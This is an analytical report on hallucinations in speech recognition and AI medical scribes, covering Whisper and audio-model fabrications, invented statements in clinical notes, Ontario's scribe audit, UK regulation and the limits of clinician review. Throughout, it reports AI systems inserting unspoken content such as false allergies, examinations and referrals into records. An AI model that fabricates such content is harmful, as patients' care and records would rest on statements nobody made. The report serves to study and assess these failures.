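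Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight services on people with dysarthria, a disorder that weakens control of the speech muscles. The leading systems had word error rates of only 1% to 2% on mild cases, but every system exceeded 51% on severe cases, where language models that take audio directly did no better than conventional services. OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes switched into other languages. Instructing it to transcribe word for word reduced this and lowered its error rate on severe cases from 60.1% to 52.9%. The study did not count fabricated text, so its results don't show whether the systems invented sentences or only misrecognized speech.

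Language models that take audio directly can invent speech. *HalluAudio* (2026) reports how eleven such models answered when asked what the speaker says in a recording without intelligible speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio-Preview produced a remark about rising tuition costs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote "She asked if I had seen the movie." Another model produced a message thanking viewers for watching. The question may have encouraged such answers because it implied that there was a speaker.

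*MECAT* (2025) shows similar failures on two clips without discernible speech, and newer versions can still make them. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either clip, but the later Gemini 3 Flash described a man talking continuously in one of them. These single examples are not enough to estimate a failure rate, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

Independent test results for one AI scribe do not apply to another. O'Kane and colleagues tested Heidi and DigitalTCO, but not Nabla, Abridge or DAX Copilot. Nabla's claim of zero hallucinations on 187 clips comes from its own staff, so a hospital should treat it as a vendor's figure.

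### Whether the fault is "solvable"

William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told AP in 2024 that the fault "seems solvable", and experiments on Whisper's internal workings support him. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that the decoder's activations clearly separate speech from non-speech, even when the model produces confident text for both. The model therefore already contains the information it needs to output no text when there is no speech, but the decoder has to be made to use it.

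Whisper's almost total failure on city noise is avoidable, since other designs do much better without any special repair. Wang and colleagues tested Conformer-CTC-Large, an Nvidia model that matches text to successive slices of audio, whereas Whisper composes text word by word. The Nvidia model produced text for 13.52% of the UrbanSound8K clips, slightly fewer than their repaired version of Whisper did.

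A repair helps only those who install it, and some companies run Whisper on software that lacks protections the original had. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, does not offer Whisper's settings for the no-speech, confidence and repetition checks. A vendor could switch to vLLM for speed and get more fabricated text from the same model.

Saunders's claim looks right for long silences and background noise, at least in the sense that engineers can remove most of the fabricated text with acceptable trade-offs. Nobody has yet shown the same for hesitant speech. Zolkepli's collection of difficult recordings includes 187 aphasia clips, but he does not report his repaired model's results on them separately.

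## How a clinical note can add statements that the transcript lacks

A clinical note can contain false statements even when the transcript is perfect, because the language model that drafts the note predicts likely text, and clinical notes contain many stock phrases. If nobody mentions a subject that notes normally cover, the model may insert the usual phrase instead of leaving the heading empty.

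### One false line, two possible origins

Take the patient with the three-week cough and the blood pressure tablet. Suppose she is allergic to penicillin, but neither she nor the doctor mentions allergies during the visit. The same false line can reach her record in two ways:

| Stage | Invented in the transcript | Invented in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Nothing about allergies | Nothing about allergies |
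| Transcript | "No, no allergies", written over a pause while the doctor typed | Nothing about allergies |
| Note | No known drug allergies | No known drug allergies |

The finished note is identical whether the false statement was added during transcription or when the note was written. A person or an automatic check like Nabla's that compared the note with the transcript would find the second error but accept the first as correct, because it also appears in the transcript. Finding both errors requires the source recording. They also need different fixes, since removing silence before transcription might prevent the first but not the second.

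A language model can also add something that sounds like medical reasoning. Some blood pressure tablets cause a cough, so the model might write "cough probably due to medication" although the doctor never suggested it. Even if the guess were right, the note would credit the doctor with a judgement she had not made.

Errors that patients in England reported to Healthwatch are hard to trace for the same reason. The Next Web describes one scribe that replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name, and another that left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. The first looks like a transcription error and the second like a summarizing error, but nobody could confirm either from the finished document.

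### What doctors found in 450 test notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured the errors that arise at the note stage. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, ready-made transcripts of mock primary care consultations and had it write the notes. The researchers all worked for Tortus, which makes an AI scribe, and they took their starting prompts (the written instructions to the model) from that product.

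The team ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly to compare prompts. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of a note, then looked for relevant transcript sentences that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| Type of error | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
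|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in the note without support in the transcript | 12,999 | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Relevant sentence in the transcript missing from the note | 49,590 | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

The average note had 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47% works out at 42 unsupported sentences per 100 notes, 19 of them major. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that 44% of the unsupported sentences were major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions, and conclude that unsupported sentences are more likely to cause harm. That is true of any single error, but omissions were so much more common that there were 64 major ones per 100 notes, more than three times the number of major unsupported sentences.

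The researchers used "hallucination" to mean more than fabricated text. Of the 191 unsupported sentences, 82 were fabrications with no basis in the transcript, 56 contradicted something in the consultation, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 guessed at a cause. The fabrications accounted for about 0.6% of note sentences. Major errors were most common in the plan, which sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients.

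These rates cover only the step from transcript to note. If a transcript had contained an invented sentence, the reviewers would have counted it as support for the note. The rates are also averages over good and bad prompts, so they do not describe any product. One experiment supplied 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences. The total of 450 notes seems to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison.

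### How much the instructions matter

The differences between experiments are more informative than the average. Each row of this table covers 25 notes:

| Instructions to the model | Major unsupported statements | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Headings to fill in, with an order to add nothing | 4 | 24 |
| A more detailed template, stricter style rules and an "unknown" option | 1 | 10 |
| First extract a list of facts, then write the note | 25 | 47 |
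| Fixed data fields, after several rounds of revision | 2 | 0 |

Extracting the facts before writing the note led to six times as many major unsupported statements as the first prompt. Asgari and colleagues do not establish why, but the model may lose or change something during the extra step. A later template method also produced more major unsupported statements than the prompt with the "unknown" option, so a vendor that redesigns its notes can bring back errors it had removed.

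The "unknown" option gives the model something correct to write when nobody has mentioned allergies. Without such an option, a template can lead the model to invent an answer. The prompt in the second row told GPT-4 always to record whether the patient had drug allergies and to include every important negative finding, such as the absence of fever. If the conversation covered neither, the model could follow those rules only by guessing or by admitting that it did not know.

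Instructing a model not to add unsupported statements helps less than some doctors believe. Ian Pun, a family doctor in Scarborough, Ontario, who built his own scribe, told Wendy Glauser for *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* that the scribe does not hallucinate when he instructs it to draw only on the transcript. He called hallucination a "perpetual myth" among people who never use AI. But the GPT-4 prompts in the first two rows both included instructions, partly in capital letters, not to add anything that the transcript did not mention, and one included a warning that every decision was "life or death". GPT-4 still added unsupported statements under both prompts.

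Pun may well be using a better model, since the GPT-4 in these experiments dates from 2023. But his experience is weak evidence about rare errors. With one or two major unsupported statements per 25 notes, a doctor could easily go a day without encountering one.

### Two recordings and 20 approved scribes in Ontario

Ontario's government tested whole products, from the audio to the finished note, whereas Asgari and colleagues tested one model on clean transcripts. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, wanted a list of approved AI scribes for doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists, who remain free to buy others. It gave all bidders the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Each bidder ran the recordings through its own system and submitted the resulting notes. Medical professionals from two provincial bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, assessed the notes.

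The results became public on 12 May 2026 in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). The auditors did not repeat the test but went through the evaluators' comments on the 20 vendors that had won approval:

| Error | Vendors (of 20) | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 | Referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody had mentioned |
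| Wrong drug | 12 | A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed |
| Missing mental-health details, at least one test | 17 | Key details left out, although the recording contained them |
| Missing mental-health details, both tests | 6 | Problems or key details left out each time |

Every approved vendor made at least one of these errors. The notes included "no masses found" and a statement that the patient had anxiety, though the speakers had discussed neither. "No masses found" seems to have been added at the note stage, because such phrases normally appear under an examination heading. The wrong drugs could have come from either the transcription stage or the note stage. All the vendors worked from the same two recordings, so one indistinct drug name could account for many of the 12 failures.

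The figures count vendors, so they are not error rates. If nine vendors' products invented something in at least one of their two notes, between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes (23% to 45%) contained invented content. Two conversations are too few to show how the products would perform in ordinary medical practice, where accents, illnesses and background noise vary.

The auditors also criticised how vendors produced the notes. Supply Ontario did not ask for live demonstrations, so a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result, or edited the note, although vendors signed a statement that they had not edited anything. Any vendor that did either would have made its product look better than it was, which makes the findings more worrying.

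Accuracy had little effect on which vendors were approved. It was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%), while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Vendors needed at least 371 points overall, with no minimum for any single criterion, so a scribe could have passed with a score of zero for the accuracy of its notes.

### How the government and doctors replied

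Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, told reporters that doctors make the final decisions on prescriptions and other treatment, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). He stressed that the hallucinations had appeared in tests, not in real-world use. In CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, he said the government was still reviewing the various scribes during the testing.

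Crawford is right about where the evaluators found the errors, but that is limited reassurance because the 20 vendors passed and doctors can buy their products. Spence, the auditor general, said that her doctor had used a scribe at a recent appointment and that she had asked for the text to be checked.

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight in future purchases. It considered the existing balance appropriate when the mandatory and scored requirements were taken together. Vendors had met the mandatory requirements, including the one for comprehensive notes, by declaring that they complied. The agency agreed to set minimum scores but mentioned only security and privacy when explaining them. It also promised to consider live demonstrations and to study whether scribes could require users to confirm that they had reviewed each note.

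Several doctors told Glauser that the auditors had overlooked the physician's duty to check the notes. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared a scribe's draft to a medical student's notes, which a doctor would also correct. The audit does mention OntarioMD's guidelines on manual review, but the auditors objected that the approved software did not make doctors confirm that they had done it. The next section discusses how many errors such a review catches.

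Henry Li, an emergency doctor in Edmonton who helped to develop a scribe, said that the tests took place in 2024 and that models had since become much more accurate. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a June meeting at which Spence spoke, applies the findings to tools in use through summer 2025. Li's date fits the procurement timetable better, because vendors had to complete the test before joining the approved list, which took effect in April 2025. Vendors have probably updated the tested products many times since then, but without a new test it is unknown whether those updates reduced invention.

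In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, two Ontario family doctors who use scribes argue that the press focused on the wrong finding. They think the greater failing was Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' claims about themselves. Their criticism is mostly about security and privacy, where 11 of the 20 vendors had supplied no independent audit report, but it also applies to accuracy.

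### What British GPs report

*Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a preprint, shows how scribes look to doctors who use them with real patients. It reports an online survey of 1,003 British GPs from August 2025, of whom 141 (14%) were using a scribe. Among those users:

- 80% spent less time on documentation and 70% felt less mental strain.
- 55% rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones.
- 32% saw errors often or always.
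- 14% reported errors with significant to critical implications.

Users reported errors most often in consultations with several people, with complex medical histories, or in languages other than English.

A doctor can reasonably value an AI scribe despite finding mistakes in its work, because a fuller note with one wrong line may seem better than a hurried note that leaves out half the conversation. But the survey covers only the errors that GPs noticed, and it does not separate invented statements from mishearings or omissions.

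Heidi supplied 86% of these users. In the dental test described earlier, Heidi's transcripts of 200 dictated records contained no invented text. That result is compatible with the GPs' findings and does not guarantee accurate notes, because the dental test covered transcripts of one person reading aloud, while the GPs judged notes of live conversations and counted errors of every kind.

### Time, burnout and the notes doctors write themselves

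The main argument for scribes is that they save doctors time and reduce burnout. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that his scribe lets him look at patients instead of his laptop and gets him home 30 minutes earlier. Glauser also cites two American studies. One, at five academic medical centres, linked scribes to 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of patient care. The other followed 263 physicians, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe.

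The fall in burnout is large, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of it the scribe caused. Doctors who volunteer for a new tool may expect it to help, and 30 days is too short to tell whether the relief lasts. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a scribe, can estimate the scribe's effect by comparing similar groups over the same period. As Glauser reports them, neither figure comes from such a trial.

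The measured time saving is much smaller than the one the Ontario government quotes. Sixteen minutes per eight hours of patient care comes to 80 minutes per 40 hours, whereas Crawford said scribes save doctors five to seven hours a week. Family doctors in Ontario may have more paperwork to cut than specialists in American teaching hospitals, but the difference is large enough to suggest that doctors overestimate the time they save.

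An evaluation of a national Canadian programme, summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute, found that about three-quarters of clinicians reported saving time. About half of those clinicians spent the time on other administrative or clinical work, and roughly a fifth used it to see or take on more patients. Around 80% of clinicians reported a significant reduction in mental strain.

Doctors' own notes also contain errors, and AI scribes would deserve credit if theirs were at least as accurate. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Their best result, from the prompt with fixed data fields, averaged 0.12 unsupported statements and 2.2 omissions per note. They conclude that careful engineering can bring error rates below those of humans.

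That conclusion is premature because different people counted the errors in the two studies. The Tortus team also revised its prompts on the same 25 mock consultations that it used to score them, so the best prompt may partly fit those conversations. In a more direct comparison, members of the team's clinical staff wrote notes from the transcripts. Their notes had slightly more unsupported statements than the model's but fewer omissions. However, doctors normally write notes from memory after examining the patient, and their mistakes may be different.

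Studies of other medical documents have had mixed results. *Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) reports that language models adapted to the task fabricated information less often than human experts when summarising clinical text. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), reviewers scored notes written by physicians and by a language model for handing emergency department patients over to other teams. The physicians' notes scored higher than the model's on correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).

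Hallucination rates vary so much with the task and the method that a single rate for "AI notes" would be meaningless. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting studies of AI medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published rates. The lowest figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which had analysed the risk to patients.

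None of these studies made the most useful comparison, which would check both the scribe's note and the doctor's own note against a recording of the same real visit.

### Who has to test a scribe before use

Published accounts conflict on whether the scribes in England's National Health Service (NHS) are registered medical devices, mainly because the official position changed in July 2026. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England issued guidance in April 2025 telling hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes registered as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), a notice from that October, still required suppliers to have this registration.

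On 29 July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, published guidance that settles the matter for England, Scotland and Wales. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) classifies products by the purpose their makers intend:

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
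| Suggests billing or record codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the conversation and the patient's record | No |
| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but its maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Saves transcripts without review and orders tests by itself | Yes |

NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA from the same day, confirms the distinction. An ordinary scribe in an English hospital is therefore not now a medical device, even if its maker previously registered it as one. The Next Web's statement that the MHRA has not classified scribes as devices is right for ordinary scribes but too broad for scribes that suggest treatment.

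The change removed less testing than it might seem, because certification by an outside body is compulsory only from the next class up, IIa. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, which covers a workshop on AI medical products, describes Tortus's scribe as "self-declared" Class I, so its registration did not mean that anyone independent had counted the errors in its notes.

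An AI scribe does not become a medical device just because it invents a treatment. The MHRA explains that unintended output, including hallucinated information, does not in itself give a product a new purpose. It expects manufacturers to reduce the risk through design before they resort to warnings. A scribe that added a blood test nobody had ordered, as some did in Ontario, could still remain outside device regulation as long as its maker intended it only to summarise.

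The supplier and the organisation that buys the product are responsible for testing these scribes. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the supplier must complete a clinical safety assessment called DCB0129. The hospital or practice must complete a matching one, DCB0160, which includes a hazard log and a plan for monitoring the hazards. The hospital or practice must also appoint a clinical safety officer and, once the scribe is in use, audit the accuracy of its notes using data collected independently of the manufacturer. These rules also apply to pilots, which may last up to four months.

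NHS England publishes a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and does not endorse any product. A hospital that wants to know how often a scribe invents statements must therefore rely on the vendor's evidence or find out for itself. The July letter recommends contracts that let hospitals monitor performance, including when the vendor updates its AI model.

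The United States and Australia regulate AI scribes in similar ways. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software for a health facility's administrative support from the legal definition of a medical device, which gives the maker of a plain scribe a good argument that the product needs no federal approval. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration took the view in 2025 that a scribe that only transcribes is not a device, but one that proposes a diagnosis or treatment the clinician did not state is a device and needs registration before sale. In both countries, checking a plain scribe's accuracy is therefore largely up to its maker and buyer.

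Buyers can do more than Ontario did. Canada Health Infoway, which ran the national programme for up to 10,000 primary care clinicians, had an outside advisory group set the requirements and help test vendors, which included live demonstrations.

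## Why the person who signs the note can miss a false sentence

Vendors, ministers and medical associations mostly respond to worries about false statements in AI notes by saying that a clinician reads each draft before it enters the record. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that this works only if clinicians read the drafts and can find the errors. They conclude that the published evidence on scribes settles neither point, because evaluations mostly measure time and workload. In several experiments on related tasks, doctors missed about half of the errors or more.

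A clinician can check a draft by asking whether each sentence makes sense, comparing it with her memory of the visit, or playing the recording. Some products delete the recording (see the next section), so she has to rely on her judgement and memory.

### Inventions that make medical sense

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had three commercial scribes write 565 notes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients. AI models compared the notes with the transcripts and counted an error only if an attempt to refute it failed. By that strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. Two clinicians checked separate samples of these errors and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12.

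Some errors would look odd to anyone, such as a patient named "Gemzar", after a chemotherapy drug, or a body temperature of 13.7°C. Others read like ordinary clinical prose. In one telephone consultation, the doctor said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible, yet the note described the patient's rash under a physical examination heading. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. That entry looks normal, but it could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

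Deaf people who read captions can check them only by whether the text makes sense. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs the Technology Access Program at Gallaudet University, told Burke and Schellmann that deaf and hard-of-hearing readers cannot identify fabrications "hidden amongst all this other text". A doctor who opens a patient's record years later has much the same problem, because she did not hear the conversation either.

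Even readers who look for errors miss some that they could detect from the text alone. The companion paper to the scribe study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), collects published figures on human reviewers. Twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words that a reader could detect from the report alone, averaging 61.8%. In another test, two physicians judged whether clinical texts contained incorrect information. One was right on 81% of the texts and the other on 69%.

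### Eighteen draft messages, four with serious errors

A 2025 simulation tested doctors on something closer to their daily work. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained a significant error:

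- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of the urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug.

Of the 20 doctors, at least 13 (65%) missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between seven and nine (35% to 45%) sent each flawed message without changing a word. So for each error, at least four doctors edited the message but left the error in. Judging reviewers by how often they edit their drafts would have wrongly counted these doctors as careful.

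Of the 20 doctors, 19 found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggested that the 14 correct drafts may have made the doctors less careful.

With so few participants, the catch rates are imprecise. If seven of 20 doctors catch an error, the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 57%. The patients were also fictitious, so the doctors had no visit to remember. On the other hand, the doctors could detect these errors using only medical knowledge and the patient's own message. Someone reading a visit note has less evidence that an allergy was invented, unless she remembers the conversation.

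Fox and colleagues appear to cite the same experiment, and report that the doctors caught a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. The two accounts should not count as separate evidence.

### How a reliable tool can make readers less careful

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a test of it in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

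| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. They were interpreting images, which is harder than recognising a sentence that nobody spoke. According to the review, fluent, confident text plausibly makes automation bias worse, though the review found no study that had tested this directly.

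Rare errors may be especially hard to stay alert for. If 1% of notes contain fabricated text and a doctor sees 20 patients a day, she would see one such note about every five working days, after about 99 notes without any. Halving the error rate would double that interval, but she might then read less carefully, which could cancel some of the benefit.

Doctors in training may be the most likely to miss a false sentence. Raka and colleagues cite a study in which AI scribes saved resident physicians 94 minutes in the record system per eight scheduled hours, about seven times the average saving for all clinicians who adopted them. Residents therefore have the strongest reason to use a scribe, but less experience to draw on when checking its notes. Raka and colleagues also reviewed public information from 25 leading American medical schools in May 2026 and found no curriculum that explicitly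 covered AI scribes.

### What the doctor can remember

A person who remembers what happened can catch errors that make sense on the page. The doctor on the telephone call knew that no examination had taken place and could have deleted the invented one when reading the note.

A false routine detail is much harder to catch than an unusual one, such as an invented violent remark. A doctor may ask most of her patients about allergies, and by evening she may not remember whether she asked a particular patient. If the draft contains a false "no known drug allergies", she has to remember that the subject never came up, and there is little to recall about a question nobody asked.

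The draft may also change what the doctor remembers. People who read a misleading account of an event they witnessed sometimes later remember its false details as part of the event. A doctor who reads that her patient has no allergies could come to remember the patient saying so. This is a reasonable concern about AI scribes, but the effect has not been measured.

Doctors also remember a visit better when they write the note than when they read one. Raka and colleagues cite the "generation effect", the finding that people learn information better when they produce it than when they review it. A doctor who typed her own notes went over each visit again as she wrote, and a scribe takes over much of that work. The doctor could instead draft the note together with the AI. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that notes written this way had the highest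 approval rates. But approval is weak evidence of accuracy, since a reviewer can approve a well-written note that contains a false sentence.

### What doctors left in their own dictated notes

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) measured what a doctor's review achieves in ordinary practice. It examined 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated at two American health systems in 2016. Software produced the first version of each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made their own transcript from the audio and compared each version with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change a reader's interpretation and so affect the patient's future care.

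| Version | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 8,161 | 468 | 138 |
| Transcriptionist's text | 461 | 41 | 32 |
| Signed note | 328 | 21 | 17 |

The transcriptionists cut the clinically significant errors by 91%, and the doctors' review then cut the remaining ones by 49%. The doctors probably faced harder errors, because the transcriptionists had already corrected the obvious ones. But the doctors had composed and spoken every sentence themselves, an advantage that users of AI scribes lack.

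One signed note described a "grown mass" instead of a "groin mass". The software left the abbreviation for "as needed" out of a prescription for the opioid oxycodone, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it.

Some doctors seem to have barely read their notes before signing them. Transcriptionists marked unintelligible words with question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in, and 16 signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks. In three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Spotting a row of question marks takes no memory or medical knowledge, so the doctors probably missed them because they lacked time or weren't paying attention.

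The 2016 software made many more errors than current systems do, so its error totals are a poor guide to today's scribes. The finding about doctors is more likely to still hold. An AI scribe's draft normally goes straight to the doctor, with no transcriptionist in between.

### The reply that the doctor was in the room

Defenders of scribes argue that the clinician has just seen the patient and can correct the draft at once. This is a fair objection to both experiments. The doctors in the simulation had never met their patients. In the dictation study, half of the doctors took more than 23 hours and 25 minutes to sign after receiving the text, and one took 146 days. A doctor who reads a draft before the next patient comes in should do better than either group.

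Some evidence suggests that doctors who were present do notice errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. According to Fox and colleagues, these physicians reported accidental omissions in 18% of the notes they rated, while Fox and colleagues' own strict count found omissions in 15.4% of the notes in their study. The physicians could find gaps when a survey asked about them, but they rated fewer than one note in 20, and their answers don't show how many errors they overlooked.

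British GPs' own accounts are harder to interpret. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 44% of the GPs who used scribes found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. Yet 41% corrected nearly all of their documentation, and 16% corrected a tenth or less. Many GPs seem to change far more notes than they find errors in, presumably for style or detail. Those who rarely edit may have excellent notes, or they may not be reading them closely.

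Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's 2026 preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the automated reviewer's findings may have been trivial or mistaken, so the clinicians did not necessarily miss three-quarters of the errors. In a related study, ten clinicians reached only fair agreement on which flagged errors were genuine.

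A catch rate is hard to interpret unless the study states what its reviewers had to catch, because the standard for an error can greatly change the count. Fox and colleagues gave an AI reviewer 1,295 possible errors from their scribe notes. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject any that it could defensibly refute, and 79.0% when told to apply the standard of an informal read before sign-off.

A direct test of the reply would have doctors see a patient or an actor and then review a scribe's draft with planted errors. Some doctors would review the draft immediately and others at the end of the day. Raka and colleagues propose exercises of this kind for trainees. Immediate review is sensible, but its success rate will remain unknown until someone runs such a test.

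### What would remain after a very good review

Even a high catch rate can leave many false notes when a tool is in wide use. Take the 7 million visits that Nabla's scribe had transcribed by October 2024, and assume that 1% of them led to an invention in the draft and that review caught 90% of the inventions. Both rates are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic clear, and neither comes from a study of Nabla's product:

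7,000,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.90) = 7,000

Changing only the assumed catch rate gives very different results:

| Assumed catch rate | Inventions caught | Inventions left in signed notes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63,000 | 7,000 |
| 50% | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| 35% | 24,500 | 45,500 |

The middle row uses a catch rate close to the one doctors achieved with their own dictation, and the last row uses the highest catch rate for any of the four errors in the simulation. If the true invention rate were 0.1%, every number in the table would be a tenth as large.

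### Errors that patients noticed

Patients know what happened at the visit, and some have found errors that professionals had missed. Healthwatch heard from several such patients in research published in July 2026. One, who worked in healthcare, spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it but called it a typo. Another patient, who has a communication disability, read notes on the NHS app that matched neither their memory of the appointment nor what they had meant to say. Healthwatch also heard praise from a patient whose clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones.

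Healthwatch collected 44 stories through a survey that people chose to answer, so the stories can't be used to estimate an error rate. They also can't show that patients are better than doctors at finding errors, because when a doctor corrects a draft before signing it, the patient never sees the error and can't report it. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make summaries more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes.

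In August, The Next Web reported Healthwatch's warning that errors may persist in records if patients do not catch them. The article called the patient the person least equipped to know what the note should contain. That is true of a drug dose or a scan result, but much less true of the patient's own history. The patient whose scribe note mentioned Prozac would have known whether they took it. Patients also have only one appointment to remember, while the doctor may have 20.

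Patients can help catch false sentences only if they see their notes and know that software wrote them. In a representative YouGov poll of 4,039 adults, commissioned by Healthwatch in April 2026, nearly 90% of those who had had an appointment in the past year were unaware of any scribe, although in many cases there may not have been one. Of all respondents, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text. Many people would therefore be relying on that check, though nobody has measured how often it succeeds.

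### Sign-off, highlighted passages and links to the transcript

The simplest way to strengthen review is to require it. In 2024, Nabla told Burke and Schellmann that its tool required clinicians to edit and approve notes, but that this could change. Ontario's approved scribes had no required sign-off. Such a requirement gives clinicians a chance to read the note, but it cannot make them read carefully. The doctors in the dictation study had signed all 217 notes, including the ones with visible blanks.

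Software could instead highlight the passages that most need attention. One option is to mark words with low confidence scores from the speech model, but an invented stock phrase can score as well as real speech. Another is to mark statements that fail an automatic check against the transcript, like Nabla's. Fox and colleagues put one known error into each of a set of notes and tested such checks on them. A simple check for faithfulness flagged 84% of the notes with an added or altered statement and 8.9% of the correct notes. It therefore worked well for inventions at the note stage, but it flagged only 9.6% of the notes with a missing fact, barely above its false alarm rate.

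The software caught more omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct ones. On notes from real scribes, it flagged 85.1% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those in which the researchers had found no error. The researchers may have missed errors in some of those notes. Still, a doctor who saw warnings on nearly half of her apparently sound notes would probably start to ignore them. Fox works for Composo, which runs such automated checks, so the company has an interest in the results.

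These tests measured what the software flagged, but a highlight protects a patient only if the doctor acts on it. The closest evidence on whether doctors do is the dictation study, in which 16 signed notes still contained their question marks.

The third aid is a link from each sentence in the note to the matching passage in the transcript, so the doctor doesn't have to search for it. No trial of such links with AI scribes seems to have been published. In the closest study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, a figure they call an optimistic upper bound. Links should work better for invented statements than for omissions, because a sentence with no matching passage would stand out, whereas a missing fact has no sentence in the note to link from.

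Highlights and links to the transcript can't show the signer that the speech model invented a sentence, because the transcript contains that sentence too. A link has to lead to the audio to help the signer catch the error.

### Who is responsible for a signed note

In practice, the clinician who signs the note is responsible for it, and the doctors who defended AI scribes after Ontario's audit considered it their duty to check the draft. Hospitals and suppliers have duties too. England, for example, requires both to carry out safety assessments.

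It is less clear who would pay for harm from a false sentence. Healthwatch argues that the roles of manufacturers, health services, professionals and regulators need to be clear, as does their liability for mistakes. It wants regulators to agree on what clinicians must check and how. Half of the GPs in the British survey were slightly concerned about the legal risks of using a scribe. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of American malpractice cases in which incorrect information in records, such as faulty data entry, contributed to 20% of the cases reviewed.

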